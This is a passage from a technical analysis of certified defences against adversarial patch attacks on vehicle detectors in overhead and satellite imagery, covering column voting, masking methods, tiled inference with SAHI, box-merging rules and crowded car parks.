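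An exhaustive search with this method is slow. Zhou and colleagues needed 34 hours on one graphics processor to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or about 2.4 seconds each. At that rate, certifying the grid's 28,561 crops would take more than 19 hours per tile.

### Votes from narrow columns

For the ablation certificate in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi keep a vertical column s pixels wide, blank out the rest of the image and classify what remains. They repeat this, moving the column one pixel at a time and wrapping around at the edge, so an image w pixels wide produces w votes, and the label with the most votes is the final prediction.

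A patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 of these columns and can cut the lead by twice that number, so the winner needs a lead of

*2(m + s − 1).*

A lead of exactly this size lets the attacker force a tie, so it is enough only if the tie-breaking rule favours the right label. The classifier can also abstain on a column that shows nothing useful.

Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against a 5×5-pixel patch, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. On ImageNet, they certified 13.9% of images against a 42×42-pixel patch, with a clean accuracy of 44.6%. Classifying from square blocks of the image worked less well than classifying from columns.

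Salman, Jain and colleagues, in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, kept the voting rule but changed the classifier to a vision transformer, which divides an image into square blocks and processes each one as a separate item, called a token. Dropping tokens that fall entirely in the blanked-out area saves time. With 19-pixel columns, their largest model certified 38.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, compared with 14.0% for the original method, and took about a fifth of the time. Its clean accuracy was 69.3%.

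The CIFAR-10 test by Salman and colleagues is the closest published case to the reference car. They certified 67.6% of images against a 4-pixel square patch, using 4-pixel columns in 32-pixel images. But the object in a CIFAR-10 image usually fills much of the frame, so most columns show part of it.

For a small car, the vote depends on how tightly the operator crops. A 4-pixel column touches the 15-pixel car in 18 positions, so in a 60-pixel crop the other 42 columns show only background. If each column's vote matches what the column shows, "no car" wins 42 to 18 even without an attack.

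In a 20-pixel crop, the car class wins the column vote 18 to 2, a lead of 16. A 4-pixel patch requires a lead of 14, so the certificate holds. A 5-pixel patch requires 16, so the outcome depends on how the system breaks ties. A 6-pixel patch requires 18, so the certificate fails.

The 4-pixel certificate has almost no room for error. If one of the 18 columns votes "no car", the lead falls to 14, which is enough only if ties go to "car". If two do, the certificate fails. Yet six of the columns show at most 3 pixels of the car's length, and two of those show only 1 pixel. If those six abstain, "car" leads 12 to 2, and the certificate holds only for patches up to 2 pixels wide.

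Abstention could make the wider crop certifiable. If all 42 background columns abstain, the car label wins by 18 to 0, which is a large enough margin to withstand a 4-pixel patch. But a crop of empty road would then get no votes for either label, so a single mistaken vote would label it a car.

To defend better against hiding attacks, the system could report a car whenever "car" gets at least a fixed number of votes, regardless of how many columns vote "no car". A patch can remove at most m + s − 1 of the votes for "car", so in either crop at least 9 of the 18 would remain after a 6-pixel patch, and the operator could set the threshold at 9. An attacker could still create a false car by changing 9 votes to "car", and an empty crop would need to get well below 9 "car" votes when there is no attack. None of these papers tested such a rule on overhead images, although DetectorGuard relies on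 similar reasoning.

### Labelling every pixel

Segmentation seems to avoid the need to choose crops, because the model labels every pixel of the scene. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) introduced Demasked Smoothing, the first certified patch defence for segmentation, in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*. The method masks parts of the image, fills the gaps with an inpainting model, and segments each completed image.

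To recover the correct labels, the best-performing version divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five masked copies, with each column visible in only one copy. A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, so at least three copies are unaffected. If all five copies give a pixel the same label on the clean image, a majority vote will still return that label under attack.

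On ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, Yatsura and colleagues certified the correct label for 46.2% of pixels on average, against a patch covering 0.5% of the image. Results varied widely between classes. Mean certified recall of pixels was 41.3% for classes that fill more than a fifth of the images in which they appear, such as roads and buildings, but only 13.0% over all classes. The defence also reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, measured as mean IoU, from 53.1% to 24.9%.

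A weaker version, which only raises alerts, certified 63.6% of pixels against a 1% patch. Its mean certified recall was 57.3% for the large classes and 32.6% over all classes. It raised false alerts on a fifth of the correctly labelled pixels.

Yatsura and colleagues write that "robustly segmenting small objects is fundamentally difficult", because a patch can cover so much of the object that even a person couldn't recognise it. For the reference car, recovery fails with patches much smaller than that. With a 4-pixel patch, each masked copy shows 4 pixels and then hides 16, so a 15-pixel car fits in the gap. At half of all possible alignments, one of the five copies shows none of the car, and the inpainting model would have to generate the car from its surroundings alone.

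### How much of the car stays visible

The table shows how much of the reference car's length is certain to remain clear under each masking method, for three contaminated widths. These values apply when there is a mask at every position and the car is aligned with the image's edges.

| Method | Masks at once | 4-pixel width | 6-pixel width | 8-pixel width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCert | 1 | 11 pixels | 9 pixels | 7 pixels |
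| Half-image masks | 1 | 6 pixels | 5 pixels | 4 pixels |
| PatchCleanser | 2 | 7 pixels | 3 pixels | 0 pixels |
| MRCert, clean image | 3 | 3 pixels | 0 pixels | 0 pixels |
| MRCert, patched image | 4 | 0 pixels | 0 pixels | 0 pixels |

Masks 4 pixels wide don't span the car's 6-pixel width, so slightly more of the car stays visible in that column of the table. Even with four masks, some pixels along the car's sides remain uncovered.

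PatchCleanser's sized masks leave more of the car visible than half-image masks when the contaminated width is 4 pixels, but less when it is 6 or 8, because its classifier has to be correct with two masks applied at once. The larger widths are the realistic ones for a printed sheet at 0.30 m per pixel. HiCert leaves the most of the car visible, but the operator can't tell from an alert whether there is a car in the crop.

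Column voting instead requires the classifier to recognise the car from views that each show at most 4 pixels of its length. It has to do so for nearly every such view, including those that show only one pixel of that length.

Finer images help PatchCleanser considerably. At 0.075 m per pixel, the roof sheet's contaminated width is 18 pixels, and PatchCleanser uses 441 masks, each 20 pixels wide, in an 80-pixel crop. Any two of these masks leave at least 20 pixels of the car's 60-pixel length clear, or 1.5 m on the ground. At 0.30 m per pixel, the contaminated width is 6 pixels. The worst pair of masks then leaves 0.9 m of the same car clear, and the classifier has only 18 pixels in which to recognise it.

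## Cutting large images into tiles without losing the proof

A satellite scene may measure 10,000 pixels on each side, far more than a detector usually processes at once. Operators therefore cut the scene into overlapping tiles, run the detector on each one and combine the boxes. Tiling gives some protection without any masks, because a patch can't change the detector's output for a tile it doesn't touch. But several common ways of combining the boxes let a patch in one tile remove a car that the detector found in another.

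### How sliced inference works

Akyon, Altinuc and Temizel (2022) introduced the usual method, SAHI, in *Slicing Aided Hyper Inference and Fine-tuning for Small Object Detection*. It has four steps:

1. Cut the image into tiles of a fixed size that overlap, for example by 25%.
2. Enlarge each tile, so that small objects span more of the detector's input pixels.
3. Run the detector on each tile separately. A further pass over the whole image is optional, and helps with objects too large for a tile.
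4. Convert all boxes to the scene's coordinates and merge duplicates, since a car in an overlap appears in two or more tiles.

The merging step is usually some form of non-maximum suppression. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes this as keeping the box with the highest confidence and discarding other boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a threshold.

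On xView, Akyon and colleagues' best detector had an average precision of 2.1% on whole images. After further training on tiles, and with overlapping 400-pixel tiles at test time, it reached 20.6%. Adding a whole-image pass left its average precision for small objects at 14.9%, and the other two detectors showed no change for small objects either. This matters for certification because every patch in the scene is in the input to the whole-image pass, and an operator looking for cars can apparently drop that pass without losing accuracy.

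### When slicing helps

Tiling improves detection partly by showing objects at a larger scale, which a higher input resolution also does. Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* The table shows their results for one detector, YOLOv10s. The lower resolution is 1,280 pixels on VisDrone and 1,024 on DOTA. The two columns use different versions of average precision, so results are comparable only within a column.

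| Configuration | VisDrone | DOTA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, lower resolution | 33.7 | 55.8 |
| The same, plus tiles | 35.0 | 64.9 |
| Whole image, 2,048 pixels | 38.5 | 65.5 |
| The same, plus tiles | 38.9 | 68.5 |
| The same, plus tiles, with dense merging | 39.3 | 71.0 |

VisDrone images are typically about 1,360 pixels wide, and a single high-resolution pass did better on them than a lower-resolution pass with tiles. DOTA images can be several thousand pixels wide. Becker and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to train on them beyond 2,048 pixels, and tiles clearly helped, though they took about 5.5 times the computation of the single pass. A 10,000-pixel satellite scene is closer to the DOTA case. For drone photographs, an operator who chooses tiles to get a proof may have to accept lower accuracy.

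Becker and colleagues also measured how recall depends on an object's size at the detector's input, defined as the square root of its box's area. On VisDrone, recall reached 25% at 5.6 pixels, 50% at 8.7 and 75% at 14.3. The reference car has a size of 9.5 pixels, or 19 after the tile is enlarged twofold. Some masks leave only a strip of the car visible, 3 pixels long and 6 wide, which has a size of 4.2 pixels, or 8.5 after enlargement. The recall figures are for whole objects, and a strip of a car is probably harder to recognise, but they are still a good reason to enlarge the tile after masking it.

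Other recent work tries to speed up slicing or clean up its results. *Adaptive Slicing-Assisted Hyper Inference for Enhanced Small Object Detection in High-Resolution Imagery* (Moretti, Jin and Mario, 2026) cuts each image into 6 or 12 tiles and reports running times 20 to 25% shorter than SAHI's. *Group Evidence Matters* (Xiao, 2025) adds 640-pixel tiles to an ordinary detector on VisDrone. Recall rose from 0.685 to 0.793, but precision fell from 0.801 to 0.499, partly because Xiao used a lower confidence threshold for the tiles and removed only exact duplicates at this stage.

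### What tiling proves without masks

When a detector processes a whole image at once, a patch can hide objects far away from it. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) demonstrates a single patch that makes YOLOv3 miss every object in an image, including distant ones. Cutting the image into tiles limits this effect, because in any tile the patch doesn't touch, the detector receives the same pixels as it would without the patch and returns the same boxes.

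Suppose tiles are T pixels wide and start S pixels apart, and the patch has a contaminated width of w. A tile touches the patch only if its starting position falls within a certain run of T + w − 1 consecutive pixels. Since starting positions are S pixels apart, the patch touches at most

*(T + w − 1) / S, rounded up,*

tiles along each axis. *From Full Boards to Tiny Defects* (2026), a study of circuit-board inspection, uses a stride of 512 pixels and an overlap of 128, so its tiles are 640 pixels wide. With this layout, an 8-pixel patch touches at most two tiles along each axis, or four in all. The limit stays at four for any patch up to 385 pixels wide, which is 115 m at 0.30 m per pixel.

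More overlap weakens the limit on how many tiles a patch can touch. *A multi-modal dataset for insect biodiversity with imagery and DNA* (2025) uses 512-pixel tiles with a 60% overlap, so that insects cut by one tile's edge appear whole in the next. A small patch can then touch three tiles along each axis, or nine in all.

A car is safe before merging if the detector finds it in at least one tile that the patch doesn't touch. With 640-pixel tiles, this covers every detected car at least 640 pixels (192 m) from the patch along either axis. If the patch is closer, the car's safety depends on where the car lies. About 59% of cars the size of the reference car appear whole in only one tile, assuming random positions away from the scene's edges. A patch anywhere in that tile, which covers nearly four hectares, could hide the car.

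Tiling alone does not protect against a patch on a car's roof, because every tile that contains the whole car also contains the patch. A tile that cuts through the car might show one end of it without the patch, as a half-image mask does, but tile edges are much too far apart to cut every car, let alone to cut each one in the right place.

Tiling relaxes the limit on the number of patches. A certificate that allows one patch per tile still holds if an attacker puts patches on many vehicles across the scene, as long as no tile it relies on contains more than one patch.

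### How merging can delete a safe detection

Suppose one tile covers columns 0 to 639 and the next covers columns 512 to 1,151. A car at column 560 lies in both. A patch at column 60, which is 150 m away, touches only the first tile, so it can't change the box the detector draws for the car in the second. But it can make the detector draw a false box with higher confidence near the car in the first tile, and suppression may then delete the true box.

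How much harm this does depends on how the system measures overlap. If it deletes a box only when its IoU with the kept box is above 0.5, the kept box must cover more than half of the deleted one. If at least half of the deleted box lay on the car, the kept box still touches the car. The kept box also has between half and twice the deleted box's area, so an attacker can't replace a car's box with one that fills the tile.

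Many systems instead divide the intersection by the area of the smaller box. Tessl's *prediction functions* lists this rule as the default in SAHI, and Becker and colleagues found it the best rule of its type on their calibration data. But the rule is unsafe for a certificate. If the true box extends one pixel past the car's right edge, a false box that covers only that extra column lies entirely inside the true box. The overlap is then 100%, so the system deletes the true box and keeps one that doesn't touch the car. A minimum box size would prevent this, but a false box around a block of parked cars can still delete all of their boxes.

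The unsafe measure is popular because it removes fragments, which are boxes around only part of an object. When a tile's edge cuts through a car, the detector may draw a box around the visible part and another around the whole car in the neighbouring tile. In an example from Becker and colleagues, these two boxes have an IoU of 0.41, so both survive suppression at a threshold of 0.5. For the reference car lying across a seam, IoU suppression removes only fragments at least 8 pixels long. With 640-pixel tiles, about 4% of cars could leave a surviving fragment if the detector recognised even the smallest fragments. Small cars also cause ordinary duplicates, because two boxes for the same car both survive if they differ by two pixels in each direction.

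IoU suppression is therefore a reasonable choice for plain tiles, but it can break the certificate when the operator also uses ObjectSeeker's masks. ObjectSeeker guarantees that some box in its output touches the car, but the attacker may have shaped that box. Suppose the box covers 200 pixels and only 19 of them are on the car. If the car lies in an overlap between tiles, a patch on its roof also appears in the neighbouring tile, where it can produce a false box that covers the other 181 pixels. The IoU of the two boxes is 0.905, so the system deletes the only box that touched the car.

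The simplest safe merge is to keep every box from every tile. With 640-pixel tiles and a stride of 512, a car appears whole in 1.52 tiles on average, so even a perfect detector would have at most 66% precision. With the 60% overlap used for insects, each car would get about six boxes.

A better option is to give each tile its own part of the scene to report on:

- Divide the scene into cells of 512 by 512 pixels, each in the middle of its tile.
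- Extend every cell by 7 pixels on each side, so that any 15-pixel car lies entirely within at least one cell.
- Report a tile's box if it overlaps that tile's extended cell, and never delete a box because of one from another tile.

If the certificate holds for a car in the tile whose cell contains it, the guaranteed box touches the car and overlaps the cell, so the system reports the box. The system still reports cars near a boundary between cells more than once, but this adds only about 9% to the number of boxes if the boxes are accurate. Fragments at tile edges disappear because they lie more than 50 pixels outside the cell. The disadvantage is that a car's certificate can no longer come from a second tile that the patch doesn't touch.

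Assigning boxes by their centres instead would produce almost no duplicates, but an attacker could stretch the guaranteed box until its centre lies in another cell, causing the system to discard it.

SCAHI, the dense merging method that did best in Becker and colleagues' tests, also lets a distant patch lower a car's score. It combines the detector's raw predictions before drawing boxes, and it treats a pass that finds nothing at a car's position as evidence against the car. Becker and colleagues weight the tiles and the whole-image pass equally, so if both would score a car at 0.8 but a distant patch hides it from the whole-image pass, the combined score falls to 0.4. An operator could lower the threshold to allow for this, but would also have to prove that false evidence can't shift or split the remaining prediction.

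### Other steps that connect distant tiles

**A whole-image pass as a filter.** Adding boxes from a whole-image pass is harmless if they can't delete others, and they add at most one more duplicate for each car the pass finds. Using the pass to decide which tiles to process is unsafe, because a patch anywhere in the image could affect the pass and leave a car's tile unprocessed. *ROI-Gated SAHI* (Riyadh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does this. It shrinks the image to 416 by 416 pixels, runs a small detector on it and processes tiles only around the detections, unless these cover at least 40% of the image. The design also doesn't suit large scenes. A 10,000-pixel scene would shrink 24-fold, leaving the reference car less than one pixel long.

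The safe options are to process every tile or to skip tiles using a map that doesn't depend on the image. The speed lost depends on the scene. Riyadh and colleagues' filter was up to 6.9 times as fast as full slicing on three chosen images. On a set of 128 everyday photographs, always using the filter was slower on average than full slicing and cut average precision from 0.757 to 0.660. The SAHI software's documentation, OBSS's *Prediction Utilities*, shows a setting that turns off its whole-image pass.

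**Contrast normalisation across the scene.** Many systems stretch an image's brightness so that its darkest and brightest pixels span the full range. If a scene's values run from 200 to 800 and a patch contains one pixel at 2,047, the stretch reduces the contrast of every car in the scene to about a third. Using fixed limits for the sensor is safe, as is normalising each tile separately. Separate normalisation may give slightly different boxes for the same car in two tiles, so IoU suppression leaves more duplicates.

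Stretching between percentiles, such as the 2nd and 98th, is much less sensitive to a patch. A patch that changes n pixels can move a percentile by at most n places in the sorted list of pixel values. An evaluator can look up the values n places above and below each percentile in the clean image. If both values equal the percentile's own value in each case, no patch of that size can change the stretch. A scene of 100 million pixels with whole-number brightness values will usually pass this check for a 30-pixel patch.

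Akyon and colleagues allowed 500 detections per image in their evaluation. If a deployed system had the same limit, a patch could produce 500 confident false boxes and displace every real car from the output. A separate limit for each tile confines the damage to the tiles the patch touches, although the total number of boxes for the scene may then be much larger.

Xiao's method regained some precision by keeping only tile detections that form clusters of at least three. The clustering radius is 1.5 times the average diagonal of all candidate boxes in the image. A patch that creates many tiny false boxes would therefore shrink the radius everywhere, which could break up real clusters far from the patch. A fixed radius would prevent this, but false boxes near a cluster could still affect it if the patch touches a neighbouring tile.

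### The cost of masking a whole scene

A scene of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels covers 3 by 3 km at 0.30 m per pixel. With 1,024-pixel tiles and a 20% overlap, tiles start 819 pixels apart, so the scene needs 12 along each axis, or 144 in all. With 30 lines per axis, ObjectSeeker makes 121 passes for each tile, or 17,424 for the scene.

Xiang and colleagues' timings imply 19 milliseconds per pass, so this would take about five and a half minutes on one graphics processor, compared with less than three seconds without a defence. It still wouldn't certify the reference car against a roof patch. Placing the lines 5 pixels apart could certify against some roof patches if the detector can recognise a car from 3 pixels of its length, but would require 117,648 passes and about 37 minutes.

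Smaller tiles reduce this cost. Ignoring overlap, a scene of area A contains A/T² tiles. If the lines are s pixels apart, each tile needs about 4T/s masked passes, and each pass processes T² pixels. The total number of pixels is therefore

*(A / T²) × (4T / s) × T² = 4AT / s.*

At a fixed line spacing, halving the tile width halves the number of pixels processed. The table gives exact counts for the 10,000-pixel scene with lines 5 pixels apart and a 20% overlap. The last column compares each count with that of an undefended run on 1,024-pixel tiles.

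| Tile width | Tiles | Passes per tile | Total passes | Pixels, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 144 | 817 | 117,648 | 817× |
| 512 | 625 | 409 | 255,625 | 444× |
| 256 | 2,401 | 205 | 492,205 | 214× |
| 128 | 9,604 | 101 | 970,004 | 105× |

Using 128-pixel tiles with masks 5 pixels apart would require processing fewer pixels than using 1,024-pixel tiles with ObjectSeeker's default 30 lines. Running time would probably fall less than the pixel count, because every pass has some fixed overhead.

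The compute saved also depends on how the tiles are enlarged. If the operator enlarges every tile by the same factor, compute still falls with tile width. But many systems enlarge every tile to the same input size. Each pass then takes the same compute regardless of tile size, so the last row requires the most compute because it has the most passes.

Finer images take more computation, even though they allow wider line spacing. At 0.075 m per pixel, the same ground has 16 times as many pixels as at 0.3 m. With lines 17 pixels apart instead of 5, the total computation is about 4.7 times as high for tiles of the same pixel width.

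Very small tiles hurt detection. A 128-pixel tile covers only 38 m of ground from side to side, so the detector loses surroundings that help it recognize objects, such as roads and rows of parked cars. A larger share of a small tile also lies near an edge, where objects may be cut off. *From Full Boards to Tiny Defects* treats boxes within 16 pixels of an edge as unreliable. This border makes up 6% of a 1,024-pixel tile and 44% of a 128-pixel tile. Hartnett and colleagues expected that cutting xView into 512-pixel pieces would have little effect on Faster R-CNN, but this may not hold for tiles a quarter as wide. An operator should measure ordinary recall at each tile size before choosing the one that needs the least computation.

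### Why the patch size has to stay in pixels

A patch defined as 1% of the tile shrinks with it, just as it does when an evaluator crops the image. Going from 1,024-pixel to 128-pixel tiles reduces the patch's width from 31 m to 3.8 m, so certified recall could rise just because the test became easier. The 10% distance that defines a far-patch shrinks by the same factor, so a patch beside the next parking space could count as far away.

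Moretti and colleagues' method changes the tile size from image to image. Their formula gives tiles 668 pixels wide for an image that is 1,800 pixels wide and no taller than that, but tiles 519 pixels wide for one that is 1,840 pixels wide. A patch size stated as a fixed percentage of the tile would therefore correspond to different pixel sizes within a single test set.

The evaluator should instead fix the contaminated width in scene pixels and, if the tile is enlarged before masking, scale the width by the same factor. The check also has to include patches that extend past the tile's edge, because the part inside the tile can still hide a car.

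## Crowded scenes: neighbouring vehicles, lost counts and false alerts

A certificate covers one object at a time. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes ObjectSeeker's procedure as a test of whether the system can detect specific objects. The operator of a car park with 500 cars often wants something else, such as a count of the cars. Five hundred certificates don't certify that count, because none of them requires a car to have its own box.

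### One box for a whole car park

Suppose a patch removes the base boxes (those from the unmasked image) around individual cars and creates a single "car" box around the whole car park. The large box deletes every masked car box, so the count falls from 500 to 1 while every certificate still holds. Raising T doesn't help, because the large box has an IoA of 1 with every car.

None of the attacks on aerial detectors described earlier tried this, but a certified count would have to rule it out.

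The attacker can get the same result from a masked image in which the patch is still visible. ObjectSeeker puts two masked boxes in the same cluster if one covers more than 90% of the other, and outputs the union of each cluster. A false box the size of the car park would put every car's box in one cluster. A chain of smaller false boxes would also work, because each one only has to link two neighbouring cars.

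Xiang and colleagues suggest that T = 0 could be good enough for counting. This becomes partly true in overhead images if the operator limits box size. The ground sample distance is roughly known, so the system can discard any "car" box more than 18 pixels (5.4 m) wide or high before filtering or merging. If the union of a cluster exceeds the limit, the system should output the cluster's boxes separately. The certificates remain valid under both changes as long as the masked boxes they rely on are within the limit.

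Even with the size limit, one box can account for several cars. A base box must cover more than 60% of a masked box to delete it. If cars are parked side by side, 2.5 m from centre to centre and aligned with the image's edges, and the masked boxes are accurate, an 18-pixel box can delete the masked boxes of three adjacent cars. It covers the middle car and 3.7 of the 6 pixels of each outer car's width. 500 certified cars therefore guarantee at least 167 boxes, which is a weak bound but better than the single box guaranteed without the limit.

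ObjectSeeker's guarantee also covers only hiding attacks, so an attacker can still add false boxes. An attacker who hides 50 cars and adds 50 false ones leaves the total count unchanged.

Some systems count objects without drawing boxes, by estimating the density of objects at each point of the image and adding up the result. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Patch Analysis and Certified Defense against Crowd Counting*, attacked five models that count people this way. For one of them, CSRNet, a patch covering 0.07% of the image raised the average error from 68 to 113 people, and a patch covering 1.25% raised it to 312. In a shopping mall, a printed patch pushed the counts of three models far above normal and those of the other two towards zero.

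Their defence trains the models on images that keep only 45 randomly chosen pixels. It reduced CSRNet's error against the 1.25% patch to 247. The accompanying theorem concerns the probability that the densest points in the outputs for the clean and attacked images coincide. It doesn't limit the error in the count, so it can't certify the count.

### Guaranteeing one box per car

An IoU guarantee above 0.5 gives each car its own box, provided that the labelled boxes don't overlap. A box with an IoU above 0.5 has more than half of its area on one car, so it can't also have more than half on another.

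ObjectSeeker's IoU variant offers this guarantee only against far-patches. Its certified recall was lower with the Swin-based detector (34.9% on VOC and 28.6% on COCO) than with YOLOR (48.3% and 37.8%).

The variant applies its IoU filter, with a threshold of 0.8, only to masked boxes that are more than 5% of the image's width or height away from the mask. Closer boxes often show only part of an object. The variant filters these by IoA, and they can't support an IoU certificate.

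For a box that is far enough away, let B be the area it shares with the labelled box, A the rest of the labelled box and C the rest of the masked box. The final output is then certain to contain a box whose IoU with the labelled one exceeds

*(0.8B − 0.2C) / (A + B + C).*

If the detector's box for the reference car is the right size but one pixel off sideways, this bound is 0.54 and the car passes. The car fails if the box is also one pixel off lengthwise.

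The distance requirement is harder to meet in crowded scenes. In a 1,024-pixel tile, 5% is 51 pixels, or 15 m. If each car takes up 20 m² of a car park (a bay of 2.5 by 5 m plus half of a 6 m aisle), about 65 cars are within 15 m of a patch in the middle, including the car that carries it. None of them can have an IoU certificate against that patch.

The 5% margin is there to keep fragments out of a filter that would leave them in the output as duplicates. The proof doesn't depend on it, so an operator could reduce it to a few pixels for overhead images and check how many duplicates result. Even then, cars parked 2.5 m apart, centre to centre, have a gap of only 0.7 m between them, or just over 2 pixels. If the patch is at the edge of one car's roof, a mask that covers it will almost touch the next car or cut into it.

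### When a neighbour's box certifies a hidden car

At T = 0, the IoA certificate requires only a masked box of the right class with more than 40% of its area inside the labelled box, regardless of which car the detector found.

This is harmless when parked cars line up with the image's edges, because their boxes don't overlap. At 45 degrees, the upright box around the reference car is nearly 15 pixels square and extends over its neighbours. For cars side by side and *s* metres apart from centre to centre, the share of a neighbour's box that lies inside the car's own box is

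*(1 − s / 6.3)²,*

where 6.3 m is the car's length plus its width. At a spacing of 2.5 m the share is 36%, which isn't enough. At 2.0 m it is 47%, so the neighbour's box can certify the hidden car. The change comes at about 2.3 m, which leaves half a metre between the cars. That is tight for a public car park but plausible on a ferry or in a storage yard.

At 2.0 m, each detection can certify the detected car and the cars on either side of it. A detector that finds only every third car could therefore certify the entire row against a distant patch, including the cars it misses when there is no attack.

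The calculation assumes that the neighbour's box is complete, which is less likely when the patch is on the hidden car's roof. Any half-image mask that covers a 4-pixel patch in the middle of the roof also covers part of both nearest neighbours. A tight box around the visible part of either neighbour has at most 38% of its area inside the hidden car's box, just below the limit. If the detector predicted the full outline of a partly masked car, the share would return to 47%. Masks sized to the patch would leave more of the neighbours visible and make this kind of certificate more common.

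The problem is worse in harbours. A ship 200 m long and 30 m wide, moored at 45 degrees, has an upright box 163 m square and fills less than a quarter of it. If the detector finds a small boat anywhere in that box and labels it "ship", the boat's box can certify the large ship at T = 0.

A slightly higher T removes most of these cases. At T = 0.12, a complete box around one reference car can't certify another at 45 degrees, even if they touch. In the harbour, the smaller vessel's box would need more than a fifth of the area of the ship's box. But the higher threshold also rejects genuine evidence, such as an accurate box around a piece of the reference car 3 pixels long and 6 wide.

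Oriented boxes, which rotate to follow a vehicle's outline, solve the problem more directly. Accurate oriented boxes around parked cars don't overlap, so a neighbour's box covers none of the hidden car. They also prevent a single box from having an IoU above 0.5 with two cars. With upright boxes, one box around two diagonal cars 2.5 m apart has an IoU of 0.51 with each. The test set also needs oriented labels, which xView doesn't have.

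Most of ObjectSeeker's proof still holds for oriented boxes, because the filtering argument compares only areas. The merging step has to change, since the union of several rotated boxes is rarely a rotated box. The system can output a rectangle that encloses the whole cluster, or keep the boxes separate. If it averages the boxes or keeps only the most confident one, the result may not touch the car, and the proof fails. Oriented boxes also don't stop an attacker from creating one huge box, so the size limit is still necessary.

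### How many cars one patch can hide

Crowding helps the defender in one way, because a single patch can't be on every roof at once. *PatchDEMUX* uses this idea for models that list the classes present in an image. For example, if a patch can hide a dog only when placed at the bottom left of the image, and people only when placed at the top, it can't hide both.

For each uncertified class, the procedure records every patch position where that class is vulnerable. It then finds the position where the most classes are vulnerable, and the attacker can remove at most that many classes. On COCO, with a patch covering 2% of the image, this raised certified average precision from 41.8% to 44.9%.

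The same calculation should help more with cars, because there are many of them and each patch position threatens only a few. ObjectSeeker's certification procedure stops checking a car at the first patch position where certification fails. If it continued and recorded every such position, the evaluator could find V, the largest number of cars that fail at any one position. At least N − V of the N cars would then be certain to have a box touching them, whatever the patch contains.

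With the default spacing of 34 pixels between lines, the worst place for a small patch is where two lines cross. The nearest lines that miss the patch then enclose a block 68 pixels wide, and every mask that covers the patch also hides any car entirely inside that block. At 20 m² per car, about 15 cars lie inside the block and 28 touch it.

In a car park with 500 cars, some mask therefore covers any one small patch and leaves at least 472 cars fully visible. If the detector finds 80% of these with accurate enough boxes, the joint guarantee covers about 378 cars, or 76%. Certified recall against roof patches would be zero for the same cars, detector and masks, because the attacker can defeat detection of any particular car. The joint figure is more useful for monitoring the car park as a whole than for finding one vehicle. The guarantee still doesn't give each car its own box, so the earlier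 limit of three cars per box applies to the count.

### False alerts in dense scenes

A defence that raises one alarm for a whole image produces more false alerts as the number of objects grows. If each object has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alert, and the chances are independent, an image with 500 objects has a 39% chance of a false alert. If they are not independent, the chance for the image could be from 0.1% to 50%. Keeping that chance at 1% with independent objects would require a rate per object of about one in 50,000.

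A false alert also loses more detections in a crowded image. DetectorGuard withholds all its boxes when it raises an alarm, so Xiang and Mittal count every object in a falsely flagged image as missed. In an image of 500 cars, one misread piece of road could leave the operator with no detections.

With YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector, DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 4.0% of clean VOC images. If these images contain about 2.5 objects each, the rate is roughly 1.6% per object. At this rate, an image with 500 cars would almost always trigger a false alert.

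False alerts arise when DetectorGuard's classifier mistakes background for an object, or when it detects a real object that the ordinary detector has missed. When Xiang and Mittal replaced YOLOv4 with a simulated detector that makes no mistakes on clean images, the false alert rate on VOC fell to 0.9%, so missed objects probably caused most of the false alerts with YOLOv4.

Detectors miss many objects in dense aerial scenes. Xiao's baseline detector had a recall of 0.685 on VisDrone, where an image contains about 41 labelled objects, so it missed around 13 per image. If the classifier detected one in ten of these, three quarters of clean images would trigger a false alert. Xiao's full method raised recall to 0.778, which would reduce these alerts, but precision fell from 0.801 to 0.595.

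A local alarm would limit the damage. DetectorGuard already looks for clusters of evidence outside every detected box, so an operator could flag the area around a cluster and keep the boxes elsewhere. In a car park, though, the flagged area may be large. The clustering step links points up to three cells apart on DetectorGuard's map (about 24 pixels, or 7 m), so evidence from a whole row of hidden cars would form one cluster. A single large false box can also suppress the alarm entirely, because DetectorGuard treats all the evidence inside a box as explained.

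Evaluators should compare false alerts per object or per crop as well as per image. For example, if an alert-based method such as HiCert flagged a quarter of clean crops, a car park with 200 mapped bays would produce about 50 false alerts every time the operator checked it.

### A patch on every vehicle

A fleet owner can put a printed patch on every vehicle's roof. A certificate that assumes one patch per frame then no longer applies, and neither does the joint guarantee.

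Even two patches are much harder to certify against than one. On a sample of 200 VOC images, ObjectSeeker's certified recall was 18.0% against one over-patch but 5.1% against two with the same total area.

Xiang and Mittal found a similar pattern with DetectorGuard on 50 VOC images, using the simulated perfect detector and a sample of patch positions. Certified recall was 8.7% against one over-patch of 32 by 32 pixels and 5.0% against two of 16 by 16, although the two together have half the area. Against far-patches, it was 27.3% in both cases. They conclude that extra patches matter mainly when they are close to the object and to each other, in which case a certificate for one larger patch can cover them all.

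That reasoning fails in a car park. Suppose the cars on either side of the target carry patches at opposite ends, one on the bonnet and one on the boot. The smallest upright rectangle that covers both patches also covers the whole car between them, which rules out a certificate.

Smaller crops or tiles can restore the one-patch assumption if the vehicles are far enough apart. In a convoy on a straight road with 50 m between vehicles, the roof patches are about 167 pixels apart at 0.30 m per pixel. If the road runs diagonally across the image, the patches are about 118 pixels apart along each axis, so a 128-pixel tile can contain two of them. A 100-pixel tile cannot contain two, whatever the road's direction.

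Cars parked side by side are too close together for a 20-pixel crop to isolate one of them. The crop extends 10 pixels to each side of the target car's centre, but at a spacing of 2.5 m the next car begins only 5.3 pixels from that centre. The crop can contain three patches, one on the target and one on each neighbour. With one pixel allowed on each side for blur and resampling, the crop could be at most 8 pixels wide. That leaves one pixel on either side of a 6-pixel car, so the operator would have to know the car's position to within 0.3 m. At 0.075 m per pixel, with the same allowance, the crop could be 40 pixels wide around a 24-pixel car, and the permitted error would double to 0.6 m.

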